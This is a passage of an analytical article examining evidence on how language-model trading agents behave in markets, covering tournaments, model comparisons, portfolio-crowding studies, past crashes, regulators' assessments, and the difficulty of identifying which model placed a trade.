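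People and bots set these prices together, so the $40 million does not measure what AI agents lost. It also doesn't show that any one trader was inconsistent. If three traders each offer to sell "yes" on a different candidate, at 30, 35 and 30 cents, the offers add up to 95 cents even if each trader has consistent beliefs. Someone who buys all three then profits because the traders disagree with each other.

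The ten most profitable accounts made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total. The top account made $2.0 million from 4,049 trades, or about $500 a trade. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the largest traders as having "bot-like behaviour" because of how many orders they placed, but a bot would not need a language model to add up prices.

### Accounts that language models run

The best public data on accounts known to run on language models come from DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament the company ran in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real money, in the cryptocurrency ether. For 21 days, agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mainly on popularity. Users could adjust settings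 and write strategies, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. All the agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with the same prompt template.

The agents often traded together. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the same team reports that 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. In 3,878 episodes, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The average overlap between two accounts' portfolios, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number at least one held, also rose from 0.30 to 0.47. The tournament periodically eliminated the weakest token, so some of this increase may only reflect the smaller choice of tokens.

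Every agent had the same model, template and market data, so there is no comparison group to show which of these caused the herding. Users may also have contributed by asking for the same popular token.

Only 16.2% of accounts ended with a profit, and the median account got back about 49% of its money. Yet users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. These figures are consistent if small accounts did worst, or if users withdrew money that their agents had never invested. Fees alone could have caused large losses. At 2.3% a trade, an account that traded its whole balance 30 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. No outside trader could take part, so the losses do not show what a third party could have earned.

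In a test before the tournament, the agents made a more specific shared error. When the organisers eliminated a token called DOGPANTS, its holders were entitled to compensation, but the agents saw the price falling and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. A buyer who understood the rule could have profited if the compensation was worth more than the price. The organisers responded by explaining the payout in the prompt.

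In another change to the shared prompt, the organisers moved a sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, which raised the share of agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

The company's second system ran from June 2026 with 91 to 117 agents active at a time. They traded contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Each agent saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which was similar but not on the list. This is stronger evidence of a shared environment's effect than the FEET purchases, because the fourth-ranked asset provides a comparison. A third party might exploit this effect by pushing an asset into the top three and selling to the agents that follow.

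Betting against the agents' choices would have earned little. When the agents bought assets that had just risen, their picks did about 0.08% worse over the next hour than random picks from assets that had also just risen. That gap is less than the 0.11% it costs to buy and sell at the system's usual fee.

These agents won on 41% of their trades over four days, compared with 50% for human customers of the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. Barton and colleagues report the losses and withdrew three of their earlier findings, but all the figures come from the company that built the agents.

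### Trials that compare models

Live contests give several models equal funds and let them trade. In Alpha Arena, which Barton and colleagues mention, six models each had $10,000 to trade on the exchange Hyperliquid. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes another real-money contest, on Kalshi and Polymarket. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), the models in Prediction Arena generally lost money.

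A contest with one account per model is weak evidence of which model trades best. In DX Research Group's tests, results differed by about $3,500 between groups with identical prompts. Shifting the same instructions by 15 minutes turned a $21 gain into an $88 loss. A contest would need many accounts per model, over many separate periods, to show that one model is easier to exploit than another.

Barton and colleagues avoided some of this noise by giving three recent models the same 416 recorded market situations. The models made decisions of almost identical quality but differed in consistency. In a version where they had to trade and were asked about each situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, while two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. Copies of one model can make very different trades with identical information, so a third party may learn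 little about what an agent will do next by testing a copy. The FEET purchases show, however, that agents on an older Qwen model could still act together when something drew them to the same token.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* compared models in a market for ordinary goods. The company carried out the deals from only one copy of the market, in which 69 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.5, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5 come from other copies, in which no goods changed hands, so the $38 sale of the broken bike was not carried out.

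Anthropic used 782 deals across the four copies to estimate how much the model affected the price. Adding Opus's estimated advantages as a buyer and as a seller suggests that a dealer using Opus to buy from Haiku agents and sell to other Haiku agents would make about $5.13 an item, more than 40% of the median price. The dealer would first have to find a second person who wanted the item. Anthropic warns that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities rather than bargaining better.

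The company has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model gets better deals, but the participants' preferences only weakly supported that conclusion. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed copy and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

### Similar portfolios and shorter-lived signals

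AI may also be leading large investors to make more similar trades. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports that a study of nearly one million fund holdings found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread. But the study, Meng and Chen's *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), gives the number of holdings as 99.5 million, and the increase in similarity it reports comes from a simulation.

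Large investment managers disclose the holdings in quarterly filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Meng and Chen used the holdings' statistical properties to generate artificial portfolios. They measured the similarity of two portfolios from 0 (no shares in common) to 1 (the same shares in the same proportions). Average similarity in the simulation rose by 42% between 2013 and 2024, from 0.21 to 0.30. In one caption, Meng and Chen describe these results as coming from the filings, which could explain the newspaper's account.

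Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, measures the actual portfolios and finds a much smaller change:

| | Simulated portfolios | Actual portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013 to 2024 | 2013–2016 compared with 2016–2022 |
| Average similarity | 0.21 to 0.30 | 0.089 to 0.100 |
| Increase | 42% | 12% |

The actual portfolios were also less than half as similar as the simulated ones. The samples differ because the earlier paper includes only managers with at least $500 million, but a simulation that matched the filings should still produce a smaller gap.

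Portfolios can become more similar without anyone trading. Suppose two funds each have half their money in Apple and the other half in a company that only they own. Their portfolios have a similarity of 0.5, which rises to 0.8 if Apple's price doubles and the other prices stay the same. The largest US companies grew quickly during these years, so part of the observed increase in similarity may have come from rising prices.

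#### Whether AI adoption was the cause

Meng and Chen have no direct record of which managers used AI, so they use the number of company filings that mention it as a proxy. In yearly data, that number had a correlation of 0.55 with portfolio similarity. Two series that both rise over time will often be correlated even if neither affects the other. With only about ten yearly observations, a correlation of 0.55 would not meet the usual standard for statistical significance, although the paper reports p < 0.01.

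Meng and Chen then try to isolate the effect of AI by predicting each manager's adoption from how much of its early portfolio was in the 50 most widely held stocks and how similar other managers' portfolios had become. This works only if owning popular stocks makes later portfolios more alike solely through AI. But a manager that follows a share index owns popular stocks and resembles other managers whether or not it uses AI. They control for this and run several further checks, but they acknowledge that these cannot rule out every other explanation and call the result "suggestive causal evidence". The data on actual portfolios end in 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about agents that run on language models.

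#### The 18-month estimate

A trading signal is a pattern that helps predict which assets will do well. It loses value as more investors trade on it. In Meng and Chen's model, the time it takes a signal to lose half its excess return is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the monthly rate at which it would fade without AI, and δ is the additional rate due to AI. They set θ at 0.012, which gives about 58 months. Adding a δ of about 0.027 reduces this to 18 months.

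The 18-month figure is an input to the model, although the paper presents it as a result. The paper takes the figure from the recent decline of trading signals and uses it to calculate δ, according to its list of parameters. This calculation assumes that AI caused all of the extra decline, but cheaper data, more competitors or the publication of successful strategies could also shorten a signal's life.

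If AI makes signals fade faster, this could reduce the scope for exploitation, because a signal often loses value when traders correct the mispricing behind it. A third party could still profit if the investors kept buying after the price reached the right level, but similar portfolios alone do not show that they did.

### Two crises before language models

Trading strategies can fail together even without language models. In August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose investments by statistical rules, suffered extreme losses when they reduced their borrowing at the same time. Meng and Chen cite Khandani and Lo's research on this episode.

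Borrowing makes such losses spread. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and $400 of loans, all invested in shares. If the shares fall by 5%, it loses $25 and has only $75 of its own left. To return to its original ratio of shares to its own money, it must sell $100 of its remaining $475 in shares. The sale lowers the price for other funds that own the same shares, and they may have to sell too. Similar holdings can therefore be dangerous even when the forecasts behind them are right.

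According to Meng and Chen, the trouble on 6 May 2010 began when a mutual fund's program sold about 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth $4.1 billion. The price fell by about 5% in five minutes and then partly recovered. High-frequency trading firms that usually stood ready to buy had withdrawn together, while automatic stop-loss orders added more sales. The programs were similar in how they reacted to falling prices. Anyone who bought near the bottom could profit from the recovery, but had to buy while most of the usual buyers were leaving.

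Meng and Chen estimate that similar algorithms caused about 39% of the fall. They say they used records of individual trades, but they describe this part of the work as a simulation in their abstract, and they said in their earlier paper that they lacked such data. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the true value of the index fell by 3.5%, which is hard to know.

Neither crisis required a shared language model, so if a future crash involves AI agents, investigators could not conclude from that alone that a shared model caused it. They would also have to examine the agents' borrowing, their selling rules and how many buyers remained.

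### What regulators have concluded

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, assessed AI in April 2026. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* quotes the committee's conclusion that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the system. The committee added that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly" and asked regulators for further work on agents in financial markets. Robinhood offered agents to its customers five months later, so the assessment does not cover them.

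The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has warned that widespread use of the same AI models could make markets move together and amplify stress. According to CNA, it recommends monitoring adoption through regular surveys and reports from firms. Meng and Chen cite its 2024 warning that strict rules requiring diverse models could backfire by limiting which algorithms firms may use.

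Surveys of firms may miss people who build their own agents. The hydrologist who wrote the CNA commentary had no trading experience, but he used Claude Code to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock. He argues that regulators who watch banks will not notice thousands of systems like his. His case shows that such a system is easy to build, but not how many people have built one or how much money they trade.

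### Who placed the order

Outsiders cannot see which model is behind an order. Polymarket's trade records identify an account, or wallet, which Kalshi's do not, but *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) describes the wallet addresses as pseudonymous. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets, notes that a person may use several wallets or share one with others.

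Estimates of how many accounts AI agents run are hard to check. CNA repeats a claim by the analytics platform LayerHub that AI agents operate more than 30% of Polymarket's wallets, which would be over 740,000 of the 2.48 million wallets. A wallet that trades at all hours probably belongs to a program, but a program with fixed rules can place the same orders as a language model.

Researchers can't measure how a shared model affects real prices unless they know which model is behind each trade. Two wallets that buy the same contract within a minute of each other may be run by copies of one model or by different models that read the same news, or they may belong to the same person.

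A broker that lets customers choose a model could compare their orders, and an AI company can see requests that pass through its service. CNA's commentator wants AI companies to disclose how much their models are used for trading. But anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers. DX Research Group ran its own copy of Qwen for the tournament, so Alibaba, the model's developer, may not have seen any of the 7.5 million requests.
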